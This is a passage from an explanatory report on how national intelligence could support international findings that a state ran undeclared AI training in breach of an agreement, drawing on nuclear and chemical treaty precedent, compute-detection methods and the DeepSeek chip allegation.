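# National intelligence as evidence in international findings of AI noncompliance

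## What a finding of noncompliance is, and how intelligence enters it

A finding of noncompliance is a formal decision by an international body that a state has broken its obligations under an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has the longest record of making such findings. Its Board of Governors found Iraq noncompliant in 1991, North Korea in 1993, Libya in 2004, Iran in 2005 and again in 2025, and Syria in 2011. A finding brings little punishment in itself, but it matters because the Board reports breaches to the United Nations Security Council, which can order sanctions.

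Inspectors mostly visit sites that a state has declared, and a state that cheats leaves the incriminating site off its list. International bodies have therefore relied on national intelligence, which is information that governments gather themselves from sources such as satellites, intercepts, computer intrusion, informants and stolen documents. An agreement limiting AI would face the same problem. No AI agreement has yet set up a body that can make findings of noncompliance, so the evidence on how such a body might handle intelligence comes mostly from nuclear and chemical cases.

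### Who does what

The supplying state is the government that gives intelligence to the body. It decides what to share, how much of the original intelligence to show and who else may see it. The technical secretariat, the body's expert staff, collects this material along with its own inspection results, assesses both and reports. Only the governing council, a committee of member states such as the IAEA Board, can vote, and its delegates usually vote as their governments instruct. The accused state, whose compliance is in question, must give the body declarations and access, and it can contest what the secretariat reports.

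A state that supplies intelligence often also sits on the governing council, so it votes on what its own evidence proves. The United States has been in this position many times on the IAEA Board. Other council members know this, and they tend to trust a piece of intelligence more when they trust the government that supplied it.

### Lead, support and ground

How much that trust matters depends on how the intelligence is used. Suppose an agreement requires states to declare large training runs, the long computing jobs that produce an AI model. A state then gives the secretariat an intercepted message naming a data centre where an undeclared run took place.

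The secretariat may use the message only as a lead, to decide where to look. If inspectors visit the data centre and find records of the run, the finding rests on those records and the message can stay secret. If the message was forged, the inspectors would waste a trip and the accused state would reveal something about an unrelated site.

Intelligence serves as support when the inspectors already have incomplete evidence of their own. For example, the data centre's logs may have a three-week gap, which could mean a hidden run or a cooling failure, and the inspectors conclude from the message that it was a hidden run. The message's authenticity now matters, and the accused state has a fair claim to see it. When the inspectors have no evidence of their own and the council votes on the message alone, the intelligence is the ground of the finding. Delegates who cannot examine the original must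 then vote according to whether they trust the supplying state's honesty and competence.

A lead can also produce a finding without being confirmed. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex. The agency's own samples had already contradicted North Korea's declaration, and American satellite photographs suggested that the two sites held hidden waste. North Korea refused, and on 1 April the Board found it in noncompliance. The Board did not have to decide what the sites contained, because the standard IAEA agreement lets it act when the agency cannot verify that a state has diverted no nuclear material, and the refusal had prevented that verification. The same could easily happen with AI, since a state may have honest military or commercial reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of a data centre.

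### National technical means

Arms control treaties refer to "national technical means", a narrower term than national intelligence. On 26 May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the Interim Agreement, which froze numbers of long-range missile launchers. According to the State Department's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, much research had gone into verifying such limits without access to the other side's territory. Under both agreements, each party would use the "national technical means of verification at its disposal", in keeping with generally recognised principles of international law.

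This was workable because each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. But neither had to change its current construction practices, so a shed that a side had always built over its missile works did not count as concealment. In an AI agreement, that exception would remove most of the rule's effect, because an ordinary data centre roof hides what the chips are computing as well as any camouflage could.

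In practice, "national technical means" meant satellites above all, along with radars and other sensors outside the other side's borders. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) contrasts space-based imaging with "human physical presence". Neither treaty defines the term or lists what it leaves out, so the exclusion of informants and stolen documents is an inference, though a strong one. The word "technical" suggests instruments, and the condition about international law is hard to reconcile with agents who break the host state's criminal law. The promise not to interfere is the strongest evidence, because if informants counted as national technical means, each superpower would have promised to leave the other's spies in its ministries alone. Computer intrusion is technical, but the same objection applies,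 since a state that repaired its own servers to keep intruders out would be in breach.

A stolen document falls outside the term "national technical means", so the treaty does not protect the way the supplying state got it, but the document can still have value as evidence. Some writers on AI use the term more broadly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) defines it as any method a state can use without the approval of the state it is watching, which on its face would cover an informant or a copied hard drive. The narrower meaning is worth keeping because it determines what some treaties will accept.

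The 1972 agreements gave no one the power to make a finding of noncompliance. According to NTI, a nonprofit that tracks arms treaties, the two parties discussed compliance issues and ambiguous situations in a Standing Consultative Commission. Each government judged the other from its own intelligence and raised its complaints there. No third party weighed the evidence, and neither side could outvote the other.

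### A confidential model and an open one

Bodies with many members have settled on two ways of getting a government's intelligence to the people who vote.

Under the IAEA's model, states supply intelligence in confidence. The agency's Statute asks members to provide whatever information they judge helpful, and no state has to accuse another publicly. The secretariat compares what it receives with the accused state's declarations, its own inspection results and open sources, then puts questions to that state in its own name. The Director General reports to the Board. The United States and other governments supplied the documents on Iran's alleged weapons work in this way. The arrangement protects the supplying state, but the accused state has to answer questions whose origin it may not be able to see, so some proposals would make accusers argue their case openly.

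Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member may demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any place on another member's territory. The requesting member must put its name to the request and supply "all appropriate information on the basis of which a concern has arisen". The article does not mention national technical means or restrict the kind of information, so an informant's account could support a request.

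Article IV of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is stricter about the evidence needed to request an inspection. The treaty dates from 1996 and is not in force because several states whose ratification it needs, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. It protects national technical means in terms close to those of 1972: no party "shall be precluded from using information obtained by national technical means of verification", provided that it respects international law and the sovereignty of states. Parties may not interfere with such means, though they may protect sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty. A request for an inspection must rest on data from the treaty's own network of sensors, on technical information from national technical means, or on both, so a stolen memorandum alone cannot support one.

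The voting rules differ as much as the rules on evidence.

| Governing council | Members | Vote on an inspection | Vote on a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors | 35 | No vote needed; the secretariat requests access | Simple majority of those voting for or against |
| Chemical weapons Executive Council | 41 | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of all members object within 12 hours | Two-thirds of all members |
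| Test ban Executive Council (not in force) | 51 | Goes ahead only if at least 30 members approve within 96 hours | Two-thirds of all members |

Stopping a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention takes 31 votes, while starting an inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes 30, so an abstention helps the accuser under the first treaty and the accused under the second. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bars the requesting state and the state to be inspected from voting on whether to stop an inspection. Abstentions matter just as much for findings of noncompliance. When the IAEA Board found Iran in noncompliance in June 2025, 19 members voted for, 3 voted against and 11 abstained. The resolution passed, but it would have failed under a rule requiring two-thirds of all members, or 24 votes.

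A state that openly accuses another also risks a review of its own conduct. Under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, once the inspectors report, the executive council considers whether a breach occurred and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. A government that quietly passes a bad document to the IAEA faces no such review.

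### What exists for AI

As of December 2026, neither model has an AI counterpart. The closest is an arrangement between the United States and China. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next day, as President Xi Jinping ended a state visit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents that statement alongside one from China's State Council, which is nearly identical but uses the word "AI". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two commitments.

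In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that when the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

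None of this creates an obligation that anyone could breach. Lonergan (2026) pointed out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the September measures have no enforcement or verification mechanisms. They are better understood as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other. An incident channel could carry a warning drawn from intelligence, but it has no secretariat to test the warning and no council to vote on it.

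Private draft treaties have gone further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, would ban training runs above one threshold and require advance reporting of those above a lower one. A party that discovers a run over the limits, "whether through the Party's own verification efforts or otherwise", must report it to the agreement's technical body and halt it. The words "or otherwise" could cover a discovery made through an intercept or a defector. But a government can halt only a run within its own reach, so the clause fits self-reporting better than accusation, and it does not specify what the technical body should do with a report about somebody else's data centre. An earlier draft, *An international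 treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows principles from two treaties that handle intelligence differently, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose checks the IAEA carries out, and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Daley's reference agreement

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes a more precise scheme in *Proving the Negative* (2026), a deliberately demanding agreement between the United States and China. Any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips would be illegal unless the state declared it in advance and it was monitored. Daley does not specify the amount. Under this agreement, an undeclared training run is one above the threshold that a state did not report.

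Each country's law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat that the two governments run jointly would receive narrowly specified reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring data. If the evidence suggested a breach, the secretariat would ask for managed access, an inspection under agreed limits that let the host protect unrelated secrets. The parties would agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

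Daley says the bargain makes sense only if both sides expect to keep developing AI and value warning of what the other is doing. A state that expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly has no reason to join. A real agreement would also need to include other countries that host chips and cloud services. It would have to detect a forbidden training run before someone has trained and copied the model, or the detection would come too late to serve as a warning. That leaves less time than the IAEA has usually had, which pushes a council towards acting on intelligence before inspectors have confirmed it.

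The scheme covers intelligence itself less fully. Daley wants monitoring channels that let the inspected state check what they collected and disclosed, but concedes that such safeguards cannot limit what national intelligence services infer from other sources. The scheme also leaves open who should judge ambiguous evidence. That gap is serious in an agreement with only two members, because their council could make no finding unless the accused state voted against itself. Excluding both accuser and accused, as the chemical convention does when its council votes on stopping an inspection, would leave no one to vote. Unless the agreement admits other states with votes of their own, it will end up with something like the commission of 1972, where each side brings its intelligence and neither has to accept the other's.

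## What national intelligence can show about AI training

The evidence each side could bring to such a commission depends on what its intelligence services can collect. To show that a state hosted an undeclared training run, an accuser may have to establish that a site exists, that it holds AI chips, that a training run took place there and that the run used more computation than the agreement allows. Depending on the agreement's wording, the accuser may also have to show that the state knew about the run. Under Daley's agreement, failing to declare the run is the breach, so a government would seem to be in breach even if a private laboratory had deceived it. Its knowledge would then mainly affect how severely the council responds.

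Even genuine material supports some of these points far better than others.

| Kind of collection | Site exists | AI chips are there | A run took place | The run passed the limit | The state knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Yes, if large | By inference | No | Upper bound only | No |
| Power and grid data | Yes, if large | By inference | No | Upper bound only | No |
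| Purchase and shipping records | Sometimes | Yes, if they trace delivery | No | Upper bound only | If a state body bought |
| Financial records | Rarely | Weakly | No | No | If a state body paid |
| Intercepts | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the speakers knew | If they give figures | Yes, if officials speak |
| Access to computers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the computers are the government's |
| Informants | Yes | Yes | Yes, if close to the work | Rarely | Rarely |
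| Internal documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | If they give figures | If officials wrote or received them |

### Images and electricity

Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how this sign becomes less distinctive as sites shrink. (A GPU is the type of chip used to train most AI models.) A site with 10,000 chips of the same class as Nvidia's H100 gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. It needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres, and few ordinary buildings of that size have such equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

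The 10 MW figure is based on one open test of an image classifier, which recognised every data centre above that size and missed four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that intelligence agencies may do better. They assume at first that nobody is hiding the site, but conclude that if someone did, an analyst could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Infrared images may show that a site is in use, because chips that run constantly keep a building at a nearly steady temperature through the day. A newer method detects pollution from the power supply. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) describes how a NASA satellite detected pollution from the gas plant that powers Colossus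 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis. The satellite's hourly readings could help to show when a plant is running. However, the satellite covers the contiguous United States, so monitoring sites in other countries would require a different instrument.

Electricity records can point to a data centre because it draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the US government has identified 137 of them, some as large as 500 MW. A foreign intelligence service would need the utility's cooperation or a way to steal its records, which may not cover all of a data centre's power use. Colossus 2, for example, draws on a dedicated gas plant.

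### From megawatts to operations

Agreements on AI usually measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. Images and power data can put a ceiling on that number. Suppose they show that a site can draw 100 MW. An H100-class chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts (kW), counting its share of servers, networking and cooling, so the site could hold some 70,000 chips. In training, each chip completes about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and 90 days contain 7.8 million seconds:

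70,000 × 4×10¹⁴ × 7.8×10⁶ ≈ 2.2×10²⁶ operations

Newer chips raise the maximum amount of training a site could do. In July 2026 Colossus 2 ran about 770,000 GPUs on nearly 1,000 MW, or 1.3 kW each. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips could in theory complete a run of 2.4×10²⁵ operations in about five days. That is 1.1×10¹⁵ operations per second per chip.

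| A 100 MW site | H100-class chips | GB300 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 70,000 | 77,000 |
| Operations in 90 days | 2.2×10²⁶ | 6.6×10²⁶ |
| Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | 10 hours | 3 hours |
| Time to reach 10²⁷ operations | 413 days | 137 days |

The GB300 column combines figures from two sources, and Colossus 2 may also contain other chips. If each GB300 needed 2 kW, the 90-day total would fall to 4.3×10²⁶. An analyst who knows a site's exact power but not its chip generation can therefore misestimate the total by a factor of two or three.

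The ceiling's usefulness as evidence depends on the agreement's limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list some proposals that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, as the MIRI draft does, and others that set the limit at 10²⁷. Under the higher limit, images can clear a state, since a 100 MW site full of H100s could not have broken it in 90 days. The same site could pass the lower limit in ten hours, so the dispute would be about whether any large training run happened. Even 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ in 29 days, and satellites would struggle to tell a site of that size from an ordinary building.

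The ceiling also assumes that every chip worked on one run. A site at full power for 90 days may have trained a single enormous model, or ten models that each stayed within the limit. It may also have been running inference, which means using finished models to answer users' requests. Warm roofs and steady electricity use look much the same in all these cases, so images and grid data prove a site's capacity but not how it was used.

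Researchers are trying to tell AI training from other work by taking measurements from the chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses five-second recordings of the power that an Nvidia H200 draws, 930 of them genuine and 680 made to mislead. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from laptop chips to data centre chips. Both methods need access to the machines, which a foreign service would have only if it had an agent in the building or had broken into the computers there.

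### Chips and money

Trade records are better at showing who owns chips than where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It located sites holding only 15 per cent of the total, but it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The bound is loose, since a million chips is more than a dozen times what the 100 MW site would hold.

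*Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests watching customs data for imports that far exceed what a country's declared sites need. Such a surplus would be a good lead but would not show where the imports went. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 1.3 kW each, that is over a million chips, but the total alone does not show what any of them computed.

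Records about particular buyers are more useful, such as those covered in Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026). *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that a rack of GB300s was among the equipment at a data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. Possessing the chips is not necessarily a breach, however. US export controls bar Blackwell sales to China, but American officials feared that a gap in the rules had let Chinese firms buy the chips through overseas subsidiaries, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (2026).

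Payments can lead investigators to a buyer who hides behind other companies. In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the research group Unemployment Labs estimates that a Blackwell GPU costs roughly $70,000. At that price, 77,000 chips would cost about $5.4 billion, a sum that is hard to move without leaving a trace in the banking system. A cluster of 2,500 would cost $175 million, which would hardly stand out in a large technology company's accounts. Financial records cannot show that anyone switched the chips on, but a transfer from a ministry to the project is some of the best evidence that the state knew.

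### Evidence from inside

To show that a training run passed the limit, an accuser usually needs figures that only insiders have. A common way to estimate the number of operations in a run is to multiply six by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Many recent models use only a small part of their parameters on each token. Cunningham applied the formula to LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese company Meituan with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. About 48 billion parameters are active at a time, so the run took about 1.0×10²⁵ operations. If all of them had been active, it would have taken 3.4×10²⁶. An intercepted message that gave only the total number of parameters and the number of tokens therefore could not show whether the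 run had broken a limit of 10²⁶.

Access to the developer's computers could settle the matter, because the training code and logs would normally contain all the figures. They might also show when the run started, which chips it used and whether the developer split it into parts. The developer's files are less likely to show what the government knew, unless they include correspondence with officials. The files are easy to copy and alter, so their weight as evidence depends on how well the body can check that they are genuine.

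An intercept proves what somebody said, but the speaker may be exaggerating or mistaken. In July 2026, for example, a leaked transcript circulated of Liang Wenfeng, founder of the leading Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, answering investors' questions in private. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. Cunningham found the comparison broadly reasonable and concluded that the chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and do much of the work that follows initial training. The transcript did not establish that Huawei chips had done the initial training, which takes far more computation. Liang also had reason to impress the investors because DeepSeek wanted their money, and a speaker on an intercepted call may have a similar motive.

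Informants can give evidence about any part of a violation, but each knows only what their own job reveals. A technician who installs racks can count chips without knowing what they compute. An engineer on the training team may know the size of the run but not whether the ministry approved it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay. Small projects need fewer people, so they are less likely to be exposed by an informant.

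Internal documents can connect a developer, a model and a type of chip. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Republican head of the US House of Representatives' China committee cited Nvidia records describing how DeepSeek had optimised its R1 model for Nvidia's H800 chips. Such records do not prove that the chips were obtained illegally, because legality depends on the date of purchase as well as the type of chip. Gregory Allen testified to the House science committee that the US had allowed H800 exports to China for about a year, until October 2023, and that Chinese buyers had bought enormous numbers. Allen also said that DeepSeek would be confessing to activity illegal under US law if it admitted training on H100s. A developer's public account of its own hardware is therefore weak evidence.

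### How far a state can get alone

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes unilateral monitoring as a valuable starting point that can detect large sites and unusual patterns of trade or power use. It also concludes that such monitoring is weak against determined concealment and against software violations, which would include a forbidden training run on permitted chips.

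Baker and colleagues give intelligence services a larger role. They count national intelligence, meaning human sources, intercepts and cyber operations, as one of six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone. They treat satellite images only as a supplement to the six. States have gathered intelligence before and may not need the other side's permission to do it. However, Baker and colleagues call its effectiveness unclear and its results "harder for third parties to verify". The second drawback is the more serious for a governing council, since nearly all its members are third parties. The layers built on monitoring devices and chip security would give outsiders more to check, but the paper expects them to remain open to circumvention until research has progressed substantially. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely on intelligence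 more than its designers might like.

Koopmanschap and Barten explain why the problem is likely to grow. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a computation limit meant to stop dangerous models has to fall over time, and smaller sites can then break it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking of new chips and monitoring of known sites to remain fairly effective, but they expect the search for hidden sites to become intractable.

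### The DeepSeek allegation

An American accusation against DeepSeek in early 2026 was close to the situation a council would face. But it concerned US export controls, which China has never agreed to obey, so no international body could have made a finding.

In December 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwell chips. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the report's unnamed sources said the chips were installed in data centres in countries that permitted the sale, inspected by equipment companies, then dismantled and shipped to China. Nvidia called the claims "far-fetched" (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Denies 'Far-Fetched' Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China's DeepSeek*).

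On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips. The official said the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia and that the US believed DeepSeek would remove technical signs of their use from the model. The official declined to say how the government had learned this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026).

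No one Reuters contacted confirmed or denied the claim. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek and the US Commerce Department did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "overstretching the concept of national security" and to the expansive use of export controls, but did not address the chips. The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she was not aware of the specific case, according to a news page of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

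When DeepSeek released the model, V4, in April, Huawei announced that its chips had been used for part of the training of the smaller version, V4-Flash. DeepSeek did not specify whether it had also trained V4 on Nvidia chips, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* (2026). DeepSeek's technical report described checking one of its computing methods on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, as the Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break* (2026) noted, but this does not show which chips DeepSeek used for the main training.

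Stronger evidence came in November from the model itself. DeepSeek had published V4's weights, the final values of its parameters. Before training, developers fill a model with random-looking numbers, whose pattern depends partly on the chip that generates them. Will DePue of Unemployment Labs recovered traces of those starting numbers and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Both versions of V4 matched Blackwell chips, and DePue confirmed the match for V4-Flash on a physical chip. The method also agreed with the developer's public statement for all 24 models whose hardware was already known.

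DePue's result supports the official's claim about the type of chip and makes it likely, though not certain, that Blackwells also did the training. It provides no evidence for the claim about Inner Mongolia, and DePue says it cannot establish how DeepSeek got access or whether anyone broke export controls. Satellites might not have helped much to locate the cluster. DePue estimates that the larger version, V4-Pro, needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months. At 1.3 kW each, they would draw about 3 MW, well below the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes reliable, though the cluster could have been inside a larger data centre.

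In February, a council would have had only a claim that an official would not explain. By November, outside experts could have repeated DePue's analysis for the council using public files, and the United States would not have had to reveal anything. But this was possible only because DeepSeek published its model's weights, and a state hiding a training run would have strong reason to keep its own weights secret.

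## Using intelligence without exposing its source

The American official who accused DeepSeek in February 2026 would not explain how the government knew. Governments often withhold this information because an adversary that learns how they watch it can change its behaviour. *MH-17 Trial* (Wolffenbuttel, 2021) gives two examples from the former Yugoslavia. After armed groups noticed Predator drones observing them, helicopters shot the drones down. Bosnian Serbs who realised that satellite images could serve as evidence waited for cloud cover or used places that satellites could not easily see.

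A state that exposes an intelligence source to prove one breach may lose the means of detecting the next. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, still considers sharing intelligence critical to verifying arms control agreements, because intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of hidden activity and international bodies have the legitimacy to investigate. States will share intelligence only if they can limit what they reveal.

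### What a disclosure gives away

A satellite image reveals the satellite's resolution, and the shadows in it reveal the time of day. In August 2019 President Trump posted a photograph of a damaged launch site in Iran, and amateur trackers soon worked out which American spy satellite had taken it. That kind of loss is only partial, because the satellite keeps flying and the adversary cannot easily hide a large building from it.

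Once an intercepted call is published, the speakers will learn which line is tapped and stop using it, so the state that supplied the call loses everything else it would have heard there. Revealing a computer intrusion can do that state more harm, because the target will close the hole and then look for the same flaw in its other networks. If the target finds the intruder before anyone makes an accusation, it can also leave false training logs for the intruder to copy.

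The content of a report can expose an informant even when the supplying state removes the name. If only a dozen engineers knew how many tokens went into a training run, publishing the number narrows the search to those dozen people. A document can also identify its source, because an organisation can give each reader a copy with slightly different wording. Releasing a document can therefore do about as much damage as exposing the person or intrusion that supplied it.

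The table ranks the kinds of collection by how much harm revealing them would do, from least to most. The order is a judgement, and some cases will not fit it.

| Kind of collection | What the accused state learns | What the supplying state may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial images, public trade records | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Government satellite images | How sharp the images are and when the satellite looked | Some future sightings |
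| Unpublished bank, power and shipping records | Which company or official cooperated | That partner, and others who fear the same exposure |
| Intercepts | Which line or system the service reads | Everything else on that line |
| Access to computers | That someone got in, and often how | That access, and other targets with the same flaw |
| Informants | Who could have known | A person's freedom or life, and future recruits |

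This order is awkward for AI, because the material that can show that a training run took place, and how large it was, comes mostly from the bottom three rows. The IAEA has been better placed, because a satellite image can direct its inspectors to a site where they may find physical traces of nuclear material. A training run may leave only logs, which the host can delete.

Revealing intelligence also does less harm as time passes. A call recorded six years ago on a line nobody uses any more gives away little. But Daley's agreement would depend on detecting a forbidden run before someone has copied the model, so its council would want the evidence when revealing it does the most harm.

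### From a tip to full release

Supplying states and international bodies can limit these harms in several ways. The table applies them to the earlier example of an intercepted message about an undeclared training run at a data centre, starting with the method that reveals least.

| Method | What the body can then assert | Who must trust whom |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | "Our inspectors found records of the run" | The secretariat trusts the supplying state enough to spend a visit |
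| Summary without the origin | "We have information that a run took place" | The council trusts the secretariat, and both trust the supplying state |
| Public replacement | "These images and records, which anyone can buy, show the site" | Everyone trusts the commercial seller and the analysts |
| Closed briefing | "Council members have seen the evidence" | Delegates trust the supplying state to show genuine material, and it trusts them to keep quiet |
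| Cleared examiner | "Our examiner saw the originals, and they support the claim" | Everyone trusts the examiner, who trusts the supplying state to show the whole record |
| Full release | "Here is the message, and anyone may test it" | Nobody has to trust the supplying state, if the tests are good enough |

### Tips

States usually pass tips to the IAEA informally. Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, former agency insiders, described the practice in a 2015 study excerpted in Arms Control Law's *Rauf and Kelley on the PMD Report and the IAEA Intel Problem*. A government gives documents or files to a special assistant in the Director General's office or to the head of the safeguards department, or holds a closed briefing at its embassy. An embassy briefing may leave the agency without a copy, so nobody could later check what the government showed.

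Even if inspectors never mention the tip, the accused state can learn something from where they go. Suppose it has 200 declared data centres, of which inspectors visit 20 a year at random. It has hidden a forbidden run in one of them and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a foreign service knows. Then inspectors arrive at that data centre. A tip would certainly have brought them there, while random selection had only a 10 per cent chance of doing so. The state should now put the probability of a leak at:

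0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 71%

If inspectors visited half the data centres every year, the same calculation would give 33 per cent. Frequent routine inspections therefore protect informants as well as deterring cheats. Inspectors can add to the protection by asking for all of a site's logs for the quarter, not only those for the week named in the message. Informants at undeclared sites don't have this cover, because inspectors have no routine reason to visit.

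A tip is also not enough when the accused state refuses the visit, because the secretariat then has to tell the council why it wanted to go.

### Summaries and originator consent

A summary lets the secretariat use intelligence without showing the original. The supplying state, or the secretariat with its approval, removes whatever would identify the source, but experts need many of the same details to test whether the material is genuine. Hibbs (2012) notes in *Intel Inside* that a country may degrade its photographs before giving them to the IAEA, which makes them harder to authenticate. Summaries can also hide a common origin. If two governments each report an undeclared training run, both may be relying on the same informant, and a secretariat that knows neither source would count the reports as independent.

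In an AI case, the state supplying the intelligence could say only that the training run passed the agreed limit. Leaving out the token count would avoid exposing the few people who knew it. But the secretariat could not then check the calculation, which is easy to get wrong, as the two estimates for Meituan's LongCat 2.0 showed.

Supplying states also want to control what happens to a summary after they hand it over. Under originator consent, the body may share the information only as far as the supplying state allows. International criminal courts have similar rules, which let prosecutors use confidential material to find new evidence but not disclose that material without the provider's agreement.

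After press reports that it was withholding information on Iran, the IAEA (2009) said that the Director General's reports to the Board had described all third-party information that the agency had vetted and corroborated and that the providers had authorised it to share with Iran. It said that no other information on Iran had completed the vetting. The agency also conceded that it had "limited means" to determine independently whether such information was true, so it compared the material with other sources and its own findings.

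This assurance still allowed the agency to withhold material that it had not finished vetting or did not believe. The agency had good reason to keep such material from the Board, since an unchecked accusation can do damage even if the agency later drops it.

The consent condition is harder to defend, because it gives the supplying state a veto over what the Board learns. A government with ten intercepts could clear the three that incriminate the accused state and hold back one that points to an innocent explanation. The secretariat might also come to believe something for reasons that it cannot give the Board. An AI body could reduce the problem by settling consent when it accepts the material. A state that wanted an intercept reported would have to let the secretariat report anything in the same batch that weakens the accusation. Some governments would then share less, but the secretariat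 would know that they could not limit its report to the incriminating material in a batch. It still could not know what a government had left out of the batch.

### Replacing secret evidence with public evidence

The secretariat can sometimes use intelligence to learn where to look and then buy evidence that it is allowed to publish. The investigation of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 shows how much this can achieve. On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed the airliner over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Three days later the US Secretary of State said that the United States had detected the launch.

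Dutch prosecutors asked the United States, Russia and China for satellite images. According to the Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation of satellite data*, the United States supplied none and China replied that its satellite had not been working. Russia sent low-resolution copies of pictures it had already shown at a press conference.

The investigators had already bought commercial satellite images through a company called Geoserve. It had no image of the launch site from 17 July, and cloud had spoiled those from 18 and 19 July, which left usable images from 16, 20 and 21 July. Such gaps are normal because satellites record only 10 to 30 per cent of the time, and many follow the same orbit, so they photograph the same places at about the same hour.

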